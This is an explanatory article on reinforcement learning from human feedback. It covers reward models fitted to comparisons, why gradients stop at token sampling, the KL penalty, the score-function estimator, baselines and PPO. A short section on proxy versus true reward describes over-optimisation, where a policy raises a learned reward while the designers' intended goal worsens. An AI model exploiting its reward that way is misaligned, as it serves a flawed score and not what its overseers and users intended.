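# Why human feedback is optimised with reinforcement learning, and how a learned reward drifts from what its designers intended

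## How does human feedback enter the training of a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' output. In outline, people read two answers to the same prompt from a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and pick the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and expresses its prediction as a score. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the method to problems whose goals are hard to specify. People can recognise a good answer without being able to write down a formula for one.

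Reinforcement learning methods let a system act, score what it did, and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of a language model's training instead relies on derivatives of a known error. A person's judgement of a text provides no such derivative, but reinforcement learning is not obviously the only way to train on it.

The modern form of the method comes from work on video games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on human judgement, but such agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to score in full. Instead, they showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, fitted a reward function to their choices, and used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.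 In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that 5,000 comparisons were enough to change its writing style.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) then applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of its smaller feedback-trained model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. At the larger model size, longer summaries explain about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to general instructions. Labellers preferred the answers of its InstructGPT model with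 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by nearly the same procedure.

### Training when the right answer is known

A neural network computes its output from its input using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training means changing these weights. To train a network, developers define a loss, a single number that is higher the worse the output is.

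A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. During pretraining the text comes from documents that already exist, so the correct next token is always available. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, which for one position is just

$$L = -\log p(\text{correct token}).$$

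Suppose the text is "The capital of France is" and the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2. The loss is 1.61, using natural logarithms. It would be 0.69 if the probability were 0.5, and 0 if the probability were 1.

The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss, one for each weight. Each derivative measures how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on other text. Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes all these derivatives at once. It starts at the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through each operation in the network until it reaches the weights.

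The network computes a raw score for each token before it outputs probabilities. In the Paris example, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's raw score is $p - 1$, here $-0.8$. It is negative because raising the score lowers the loss, and its magnitude is larger the lower the probability the network gave the correct token. The chain rule then uses this derivative to compute one for every weight that influenced the score.

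Gradient descent requires that a small change in a weight produce a small, calculable change in the loss. Next-token training meets this condition because the training text fixes the correct token in advance, and the loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to that token, which varies smoothly with the weights.

### The model as a policy

To write an answer, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the network again, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. Researchers call the random draw sampling. In the GPT-2 version that Ziegler and colleagues used, each draw was from 50,257 tokens.

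The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the network gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, the whole answer has a probability of 0.18. The weights therefore define a probability distribution over complete outputs $y$ for any prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over possible actions is called a policy. In a video game, the policy picks one action after another, and the world changes in between. RLHF for language models is usually simpler, as Lambert explains. The prompt is the situation, the entire answer counts as one action, and a single reward comes at the end.

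### From demonstrations to comparisons

A pretrained model continues text, so given the question "What is the capital of France?" it may well produce more questions about capitals instead of an answer. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of the standard pipeline, addresses this by continuing next-token training on written examples of good answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations written by hired labellers. The loss is still cross-entropy, but developers commonly exclude the prompt tokens from it so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

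Demonstrations are expensive, and the loss used to train on them is also a problem. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it doesn't distinguish important errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing a different synonym from the one in the example. It also rewards the model for imitating bad demonstrations. Asking people to compare answers avoids some of these problems. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) judge in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the method for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

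The second stage therefore collects comparisons. About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, and for each of 33,000 prompts a labeller ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests. Comparisons are also noisy, since the InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

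### Fitting the reward model

The third stage turns the comparisons into a function that can score any answer. Developers typically take the fine-tuned language model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number, $r(x, y)$. They then need a loss that connects this number to human choices. The standard one comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other,

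$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players gives an estimate of who will win. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the labeller actually made:

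$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the reward model gives the preferred answer 1.5 and the rejected answer 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted probability is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is about 0.31. If the two scores are swapped, the difference is $-1$, the probability falls to 0.27, and the loss rises to 1.31. The swapped case also gives a stronger correction, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the difference is $-0.73$ instead of $-0.27$.

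Adding 10 to both scores would not change the result of this calculation. Comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu and colleagues stress, so a score of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores until the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

Human feedback enters training through the reward model, which ordinary backpropagation can train because both answers in a pair are fixed text, the label is known, and the loss varies smoothly with the model's weights. The difficulty comes in the next stage, which trains the policy.

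### Optimising the policy

In the final stage, the policy samples an answer to a prompt and the reward model scores it. No person needs to read the answer, and the 31,000 prompts that InstructGPT used in this stage had no human labels. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which for InstructGPT was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then changes the policy's weights to raise the expected score. Backpropagation alone is not enough because derivatives of the score cannot pass through the random sampling of tokens to reach the policy's weights.

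Developers rarely maximise the score alone. They also penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. For example, a prompt might have only two possible answers, A and B, to which the reference policy gives a probability of 0.5 each. If training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the divergence is $0.9 \log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats. If the two distributions were identical, it would be 0. The divergence increases most when training makes a rare answer common. If the reference policy had given A a probability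 of only 0.01, the divergence for the same trained policy would be 3.8 nats.

The possible answers are too numerous to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. The policy generates an answer, and the frozen reference model computes the probability of that same answer under the old weights. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* notes that the reference model generates no text of its own in this step. The estimate is the average logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's.

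The full objective is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

which is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, averaged over prompts. The developers choose $\beta$. In the example with equal starting probabilities, let A have a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0. Moving A from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the expected reward by 0.4. With $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is 0.18 and the move pays. With $\beta = 2$ it is 0.74, and the policy does better to stay where it was.

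Stiennon and colleagues wanted the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model had seen in training. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the labellers judged only style, so the task also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### True reward and proxy reward

The $r$ in the objective is a learned prediction. The designers would like to maximise the true reward, which is how well an answer meets their intentions, but nobody observes it in full. The policy is instead trained on the reward model's score, a measurable substitute called a proxy reward.

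Human feedback can differ from what the designers intended even before a network is trained on it, because labellers may not judge as the designers would. When Ziegler and colleagues compared choices among four summaries, they agreed with their hired labellers 46% of the time and with each other about 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 25% agreement. The InstructGPT team knowingly gave its labellers different priorities for training and evaluation. They put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about".

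The reward model adds errors of its own. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people, which no network could remove. The rest is model error, which training the policy may amplify. Beyond some point, the proxy reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

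### The pipeline in 2026

The textbook form of RLHF is still demonstrations, comparisons, a reward model and then reinforcement learning, but it is now one part of a longer process. In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert divides training after pretraining into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (where RLHF belongs) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, the score comes from a check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

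The balance between checkable problems and preference reward models has shifted. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, went through large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable problems, and a final round of training used preference reward models alongside such problems. Several open-weight developers in 2026 first train specialist models, with extensive reinforcement learning in each domain, and then train a single model to reproduce the specialists' skills. Kimi K3 combines nine specialists in this way, and DeepSeek V4 combines more than ten. The makers of ChatGPT and Claude have not published their full training recipes. When these pipelines use reinforcement learning, either a checker or a reward model scores each answer, but only after the policy has finished sampling it.

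## Where exactly does the gradient stop?

Backpropagation alone can compute the gradient only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the weights, as Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) point out in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. When a model writes an answer and a person judges it, the path from the judgement back to the weights breaks in two places.

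For each token, the network first turns the text so far into a hidden state, the list of numbers that its last layer produces. It then computes raw scores, called logits, from the hidden state and turns them into token probabilities. These steps are all smooth. The program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, looks up its embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token), and feeds it back in to compute the next hidden state. The text is judged once it is complete.

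In *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*, Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) find that, inside the model, differentiability fails only where a token is drawn. The hidden state at one position influences later positions through attention, the mechanism by which the network uses earlier text, and derivatives pass along that route. But backpropagation along it holds the drawn tokens fixed, so it leaves out how a change in the weights would have changed the text itself. The gradient also stops outside the model, at the verdict on the text.

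### The verdict

Introductions to RLHF tend to explain that the gradient stops at the human rater. Wolfe, in *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, calls the human score "a bit of a black box" and concludes that a loss on it cannot be backpropagated. This is correct, because backpropagation would need a formula for how the judgement depends on the text, and nobody has one.

Measuring the derivative by experiment is no better. A developer could change one weight slightly, generate the answer again with the same random numbers, and ask the person to judge it again. Repeating this for every weight in the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT model would take 1.3 billion extra judgements per training step, nearly all of them on a text identical to the first.

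Automatic checks also stop the gradient. A test suite runs the model's code and returns a pass or a fail, and a maths checker compares the final answer with a known one. Developers can read the source code of these programs, which they can't do with a person, but they still can't get a useful gradient from them because the result is either 0 or 1 and changes only in jumps.

*Learning Through Exploration*, a lecture script from a Boston University course, says that sampling and the environment both break the gradient. The environment is whatever receives an action and returns a reward, such as the rules of a game. For a language model, it can be a reward model or an automated checker. The script treats people and checkers as the same case.

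Tool use can add a break in the gradient partway through an answer. If the model writes a search query, the program runs the search and inserts the results into the text. The results depend on the query, but no gradient flows from them back through the search engine to the words of the query.

Reinforcement learning is also used when a verifier, not a human, checks a model's maths or code, so the human judge cannot be the whole reason for using it. Lambert notes in *Lecture 3* of his course on RLHF that the same algorithms train models against these verifiers and against reward models.

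### The draw

The smallest example is a model with one weight, $\theta$, and two outputs, A and B. The probability of A is $p = \sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the same sigmoid as in the reward model's loss. A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0. At $\theta = 0$, each output has a probability of 0.5.

To make the draw, the program generates a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and outputs A if $u$ is below $p$. Suppose $u$ is 0.6. At $\theta = 0$ the output is B and the reward is 0. At $\theta = 0.1$ the probability of A has risen to 0.525, but the output and reward are the same. They stay the same until $\theta$ passes 0.405, where $p$ reaches 0.6. The output then switches to A and the reward jumps to 1, and raising $\theta$ further changes neither.

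The reward for this one sample is therefore a step function of $\theta$. Its derivative is 0 on both sides of the step and undefined at the step, so training on it would never move $\theta$ from 0.

The average reward over many draws behaves quite differently. It is

$$J(\theta) = p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B,$$

and since the derivative of the sigmoid is $p(1-p)$,

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = p(1-p)(r_A - r_B).$$

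At $\theta = 0$ this is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.25$. The expected reward has a nonzero gradient, even though the derivative for every sample is 0 or undefined.

The two facts are consistent because changing $\theta$ switches some draws from B to A. Raising $\theta$ from 0 to 0.01 raises $p$ by 0.0025, so about one draw in 400 switches, and each switch adds one point of reward. The average reward therefore rises by 1/400 of a point, and dividing that by the change of 0.01 in $\theta$ gives 0.25. The switches account for the entire gradient, and differentiating sample by sample misses all of them. Schulman and colleagues explain that this shortcut is valid only if the sampled loss varies continuously with the weights for every value of the random number, and they cite a step function as a case where it fails.

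The random draw blocks backpropagation, but it also makes the expected reward smooth. If the program always output the more probable answer, it would give B for every $\theta$ below 0 and A for every $\theta$ above 0. The expected reward would then be a step function as well, with no useful gradient anywhere.

The gradient depends on how undecided the model is. At $\theta = 4$, the probability of A is 0.98 and the gradient is only 0.018. Asadulaev and colleagues similarly argue that losing the gradient path when a token is sampled matters little where the model is nearly certain of the next token, which they expect to be the case for most tokens after pretraining, especially function words and code syntax. But the gradient is also 0.018 at $\theta = -4$, where the model gives the worse answer 98% of the time and has the most to learn.

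### What a reward model repairs

Replacing the person with a reward model lets the gradient pass through the scoring step. The reward model is a neural network, so backpropagation can compute how its score would change if the embedding of any token in the answer moved slightly. But the gradient still stops where the language model samples each token, because sampling picks one of some 50,000 separate tokens, and the embedding can only jump from one token's to another's.

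Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) faced this problem in *SeqGAN*, which used no human judges. They wanted to generate text with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces examples and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator is differentiable from end to end, and its derivatives indicate how to change the generator's output to make it look more real. This works for images, because a pixel can become a little brighter, but a slight change to a token probably corresponds to no token in the vocabulary. Yu and colleagues therefore treated the generator as a policy and trained it with reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's estimate of how likely a text was to be real as the reward.

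One might still hope to recover the exact gradient by some cleverer use of the judge's derivatives. He and Wu (2026), in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, prove that no such method can work for every smooth reward function. The two-output example is enough to see why. Place B at 0 and A at 1 on a line, and let the reward model be a smooth curve over that line. Two candidates are

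$$r(z) = z \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(z) = 3z^2 - 2z^3.$$

The straight line and the curve both give B a reward of 0 and A a reward of 1, so the expected reward has a gradient of 0.25 in either case. But the line's slope is 1 at both outputs, while the curve's slope is 0 at both. A method that multiplies the slope at the sampled output by a weight therefore gets 0 from the curve, whatever the weight. He and Wu's proof uses the same kind of curve, a smooth bump that is flat at every possible output but higher at one of them.

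The usual training of a reward model does not rule out such curves. Its loss compares the scores of real texts, so it constrains the curve's height at actual tokens but does not directly constrain its slope there. The proof does not rule out approximations. He and Wu themselves construct estimators that are exact when the reward is a low-degree polynomial, and other researchers relax the tokens into continuous mixtures.

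When the output is continuous, the obstacle disappears. He and Wu describe the pathwise gradient, which differentiates the reward through the output back to the weights, as the recommended default for continuous variables. Whether backpropagation can run the whole way depends on the judge and on the output together:

| Judge and output | Does the judge have a usable derivative? | Does the output vary smoothly with the weights? |
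|---|---|---|
| Person compares texts | No | No |
| Test suite runs generated code | No | No |
| Reward model scores a text | Yes | No |
| Person rates a generated image | No | Yes |
| Discriminator scores a generated image | Yes | Yes |

The image rows apply to a generator that turns random noise smoothly into pixel values. Only the last row allows ordinary backpropagation from the score to the weights. RLHF for language models is in the third row. "Human feedback is not differentiable" describes only the problem that the reward model fixes, and the gradient is still blocked where the language model samples tokens.

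### Too many answers to add up

The formula for the two-output example extends to any number of outputs. For a prompt $x$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where the sum runs over every possible answer $y$. The reward appears in it only as a number. Nothing in the formula requires a derivative of the reward, and nothing requires a derivative of a drawn token, because the sum contains no draws. The only derivative is that of the answer's probability, which backpropagation can compute. A person's scores would serve as well as a reward model's if the person could score every answer.

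With two answers the sum takes a moment. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are already 2.5 billion answers of two tokens. For answers of 100 tokens, a short paragraph, the number is

$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}.$$

A computer that had scored a billion answers a second since the beginning of the universe would have scored about $4 \times 10^{26}$ by now. Almost all of the $10^{470}$ possible answers are gibberish to which the policy gives a negligible probability, but even without them there would be too many to score. If only three tokens were plausible at each position, a single prompt would still have about $5 \times 10^{47}$ plausible answers.

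The gradient exists, then, but it has to be estimated. Lambert writes of the objective itself that "in practice we never compute it exactly", and says the usual substitute is an average over sampled answers. Statisticians faced the general problem long before language models. In *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019) survey methods for computing the gradient of an expectation with respect to the parameters of the distribution it is taken over. They find the problem in supervised and unsupervised learning as well as in reinforcement learning.

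The sum cannot be estimated by sampling in this form. A program can draw answers from $\pi_\theta$, but $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ is not a probability distribution (some of its values are negative), so, as Lambert points out, a program cannot draw from it. The score-function estimator avoids this problem by rewriting the sum as an average over answers drawn from the policy.

### Could people judge tokens instead?

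The sum is this long because the reward is assigned to the whole answer. If every candidate for the next token instead had its own score, given the text so far, the sum at that position would have 50,000 terms. The network already computes all 50,000 probabilities in a single pass, so the exact gradient for that position would take little compute.

The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar point in a 2020 commentary on the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, arguing that it combined two almost unrelated ideas. One was to collect people's preferences between samples and tune the model towards them in some way. The other was a particular method for making a language model maximise a score for a whole sample, whatever the score measures. The reward model is the only link between them. Learning it from comparisons is ordinary supervised learning, and the reinforcement learning that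 follows would run the same way on a score that had nothing to do with people.

Nostalgebraist then questioned whether the second idea was needed. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", the fault is in one word, and the reader wants "Canada" to be less probable at that point. This is a preference about next-token probabilities, which a language model already outputs. The standard pipeline reduces this preference to a verdict on the whole text, then uses reinforcement learning to work out which word was at fault. Nostalgebraist proposed that annotators select the bad tokens instead. Training could then raise the probability of tokens marked good and lower that of tokens marked bad, without the cost and instability of reinforcement learning.

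Nostalgebraist granted that this did not settle on a unique loss, and that some versions would amount to reinforcement learning with a horizon of one token. That concession barely weakens the argument, because the sum is short when the horizon is one token. The claim that preferences and whole-sequence optimisation are separable is also plainly right. SeqGAN used whole-sequence optimisation without preferences, as does training on maths problems with a checker.

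The proposal is weaker where it assumes that people's objections can be attributed to specific tokens, because many cannot. An answer may omit an important warning even though none of its tokens is wrong. If its second sentence contradicts its ninth, either could be the mistake. An answer can also be too long or badly organised even when each sentence is fine by itself.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested part of this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They asked workers to mark three kinds of error in long answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable statements; and missing information. The same group of workers also made ordinary pairwise comparisons. Each task took about six minutes per question, and workers agreed with one another more on the specific errors than on which answer was better.

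These results favour nostalgebraist, but others in the same study do not. On 300 examples that two workers annotated independently, exact agreement about where an error began and ended was low, and agreement was reasonably high only about whether a sentence or part of one contained an error. Wu and colleagues therefore trained reward models to score sentences and parts of sentences instead of exact error spans. They counted missing information only against the answer as a whole.

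Finer scores helped in a separate experiment on toxic language, in which Wu and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 after every sentence instead of once at the end. The worst toxicity score among four samples averaged 0.081, compared with 0.130 for a single final reward and 0.192 for GPT-2 without this training. An automatic classifier supplied both the rewards and the final toxicity scores, so the experiment shows that frequent rewards are easier to optimise but does not test how well people can provide them.

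Both experiments still used PPO as the training algorithm. A score for one sentence still covers many sampled tokens, and an early token influences every sentence after it. A loss based only on each token's immediate merits would ignore that influence, and might reinforce a confident opening that commits the model to an argument it cannot finish.

Later projects have kept collecting local feedback, usually alongside broader judgments. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators highlighted the passages they liked and disliked in two responses, then explained their view of each response as a whole and ranked the pair. *Text2Grad* (2025) pairs written critiques with labels on spans of text, using GPT-4o to write these annotations where no human feedback is available. It converts the labels into token-level rewards and uses them to update the policy,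 so it too keeps the reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist hoped to avoid. Most training still uses a single reward at the end of the answer, which *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes as standard.

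## How does reinforcement learning get a gradient from scores alone?

A program can draw answers from the policy $\pi_\theta$ but not from its gradient, so it cannot estimate the sum over answers as it stands. A standard identity gets around this. The derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of its argument divided by the argument, so

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta.$$

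Substituting this into the gradient of the expected reward gives

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J &= \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].
\end{aligned}$$

In the second line each term carries the probability of its answer as a weight. The sum is therefore an average over answers drawn from the policy, and a program can estimate it from $N$ samples:

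$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r(x,y_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

This estimate does not include the probability itself because, as Lambert explains, more likely answers already occur more often among the samples. This is the score-function estimator. In statistics, "score function" means $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, which is unrelated to the reward model's score.

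### What has to be differentiable

The estimator needs the gradient of the log-probability of each sampled answer. Once sampled, an answer is fixed text, so backpropagation can compute this gradient as it does in supervised fine-tuning. The update is next-token training on the model's own answer, multiplied by the reward. A reward of 2 pushes the answer's probability up twice as hard as a reward of 1, and a negative reward pushes it down. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek on training a mathematical model, writes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as one formula, in which supervised fine-tuning gives every demonstration a weight of 1.

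The estimator only multiplies by the reward, so it doesn't need the reward's derivative. Mohamed and colleagues note that it works with any function whose output a program can obtain, including discrete functions and physical simulators.

The estimator also requires that changing the weights doesn't change which outputs are possible. Suppose a program draws a number uniformly between 0 and $\theta$ and the reward is the number itself. The average reward is $\theta/2$, so the true gradient is $1/2$, but the estimator averages $-1/2$ because it misses the new numbers that become possible as $\theta$ grows. Language models meet the condition because the function that turns their logits into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero.

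Mohamed and colleagues trace the estimator to several groups in the 1960s, one of which was designing stable nuclear reactors. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) developed it for neural networks and named the resulting family of algorithms REINFORCE. Williams proved that, with a single learning rate, the average update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward. There was no comparable proof that training would converge to a good policy, and in his simulations the algorithms were generally very slow even when they succeeded.

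### Two outputs again

One of the network units that Williams analysed is the same as the model with outputs A and B and a single weight $\theta$. Differentiating the log-probabilities gives

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\log p = 1-p \quad \text{for A}, \qquad \frac{d}{d\theta}\log(1-p) = -p \quad \text{for B}.$$

At $\theta = 0$ these are 0.5 and $-0.5$. If the program draws A, the estimate is $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. If it draws B, the estimate is $0 \times (-0.5) = 0$. Each happens half the time, so the mean is 0.25, which is the exact gradient.

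Adding 10 to both rewards leaves A one point better than B, so the gradient is still 0.25. But the sample estimates become $11 \times 0.5 = 5.5$ for A and $10 \times (-0.5) = -5$ for B. Their mean is still 0.25, but each is far from it. Drawing B now produces a strong push towards B, even though B is the worse choice, because its reward is a large positive number.

The remedy is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from the reward before multiplying. If the baseline is the mean reward of 10.5, the adjusted rewards are 0.5 for A and $-0.5$ for B, and both samples give an estimate of 0.25.

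| Rewards of A and B | Baseline | Estimate if A | Estimate if B | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | none | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Reducing it to a tenth of the gradient takes 100 samples in the first row and 44,100 in the second. In the third row, a single sample gives the exact gradient.

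The second row is realistic because comparisons do not fix the zero point of a reward model's scores. The effect can also be worse than slow training. Williams describes how, in a model like this one, always-positive rewards without a baseline make training a random walk that drifts towards the better output but may end at the worse one. With any baseline between the two rewards, every sample moves the model towards the better output.

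### Why a baseline adds no bias

Subtracting a constant $b$ from the reward changes the expected estimate by $-b$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. That average is always zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta}{\pi_\theta} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0.$$

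Probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so any change that makes some answers more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The proof still works if the baseline differs from prompt to prompt, as long as it does not depend on which answer the program drew. A prompt-specific baseline is useful because prompts vary in difficulty, so a reward of 0.4 may be excellent on one and poor on another. The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, which is how much better an answer is than the policy's average.

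The mean reward is a sensible baseline but not generally the best one. In the two-output model, both samples give the same gradient estimate when the baseline is $(1-p)\,r_A + p\,r_B$, the mean with the probabilities swapped. At $p = 0.5$ the two baselines are identical. At $p = 0.9$, with rewards of 1 and 0, the best baseline is 0.1 while the mean is 0.9. Using the mean there gives the gradient estimate a standard deviation of 0.24, compared with 0.03 with no baseline. If the rewards are 11 and 10, however, the mean still gives 0.24, while no baseline gives about 3. Williams reports that the variance-minimising baseline is harder to estimate than the mean, and that Peter Dayan found only a slight gain in speed from using it in simulations in 1990.

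### One reward for every token

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is a sum. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the estimate from one sample is

$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. The same number multiplies every term. If a 300-token solution to a maths problem goes wrong at token 120, the update makes the 119 sound tokens before it less likely too. Working out which tokens earned the reward is the credit-assignment problem, and the estimator leaves it to averaging. Sound tokens also appear in solutions that succeed, so over enough samples their ups and downs cancel.

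A toy example shows roughly how many samples that takes. Suppose an answer consists of 100 independent choices between A and B, each with its own weight set to 0, and the reward is 1 if the first choice is A and 0 otherwise. With a baseline of 0.5, every sample gives a gradient estimate of 0.25 for the first weight, which is correct. The other 99 weights have a true gradient of zero, but each sample gives each of them an estimate of either 0.25 or $-0.25$ at random. After averaging over 100 samples, the noise on each of these weights is typically 0.025. The combined noise on all 99 is about $0.025 \times \sqrt{99} \approx 0.25$, as large as the first weight's gradient. Williams found the version of REINFORCE for multi-step tasks especially slow, which did not surprise him, because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

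When rewards arrive during the answer, the program can reduce the noise by multiplying each token's term by only the sum of the rewards that come after it, since a token cannot affect earlier rewards. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, because every token comes before it.

### What PPO changes

PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, makes two additions to this estimator. The first is a learned baseline for every token. A second network, called the value function or critic, predicts the final reward from the prompt and the answer so far. A token's advantage then depends on how that prediction changed when the token was added.

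Suppose an answer has three tokens and a final reward of 0.1. The critic predicts 0.6 before the first token, 0.7 before the second and 0.2 before the third. The changes from each prediction to the next, and from the last prediction to the reward, are $+0.1$, $-0.5$ and $-0.1$, so the second token gets most of the blame. With a single baseline of 0.6 instead of a critic, all three tokens would get $-0.5$. In practice, PPO usually blends these short-range differences with longer-range ones that rely less on the critic, and the KL penalty adds a small positive or negative reward at each token. If the critic is inaccurate, the wrong token can get the blame, and averaging does not correct this error.

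The other addition lets developers reuse samples. Generating answers is expensive, so they would like to take several gradient steps on each batch, but after the first step the answers no longer come from the current policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the batch. Weighting each advantage by this ratio approximates an update on fresh samples, as *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains. At the first step every ratio is 1, and the gradient of $\rho_t$ is simply $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, so PPO starts out as the score-function estimator.

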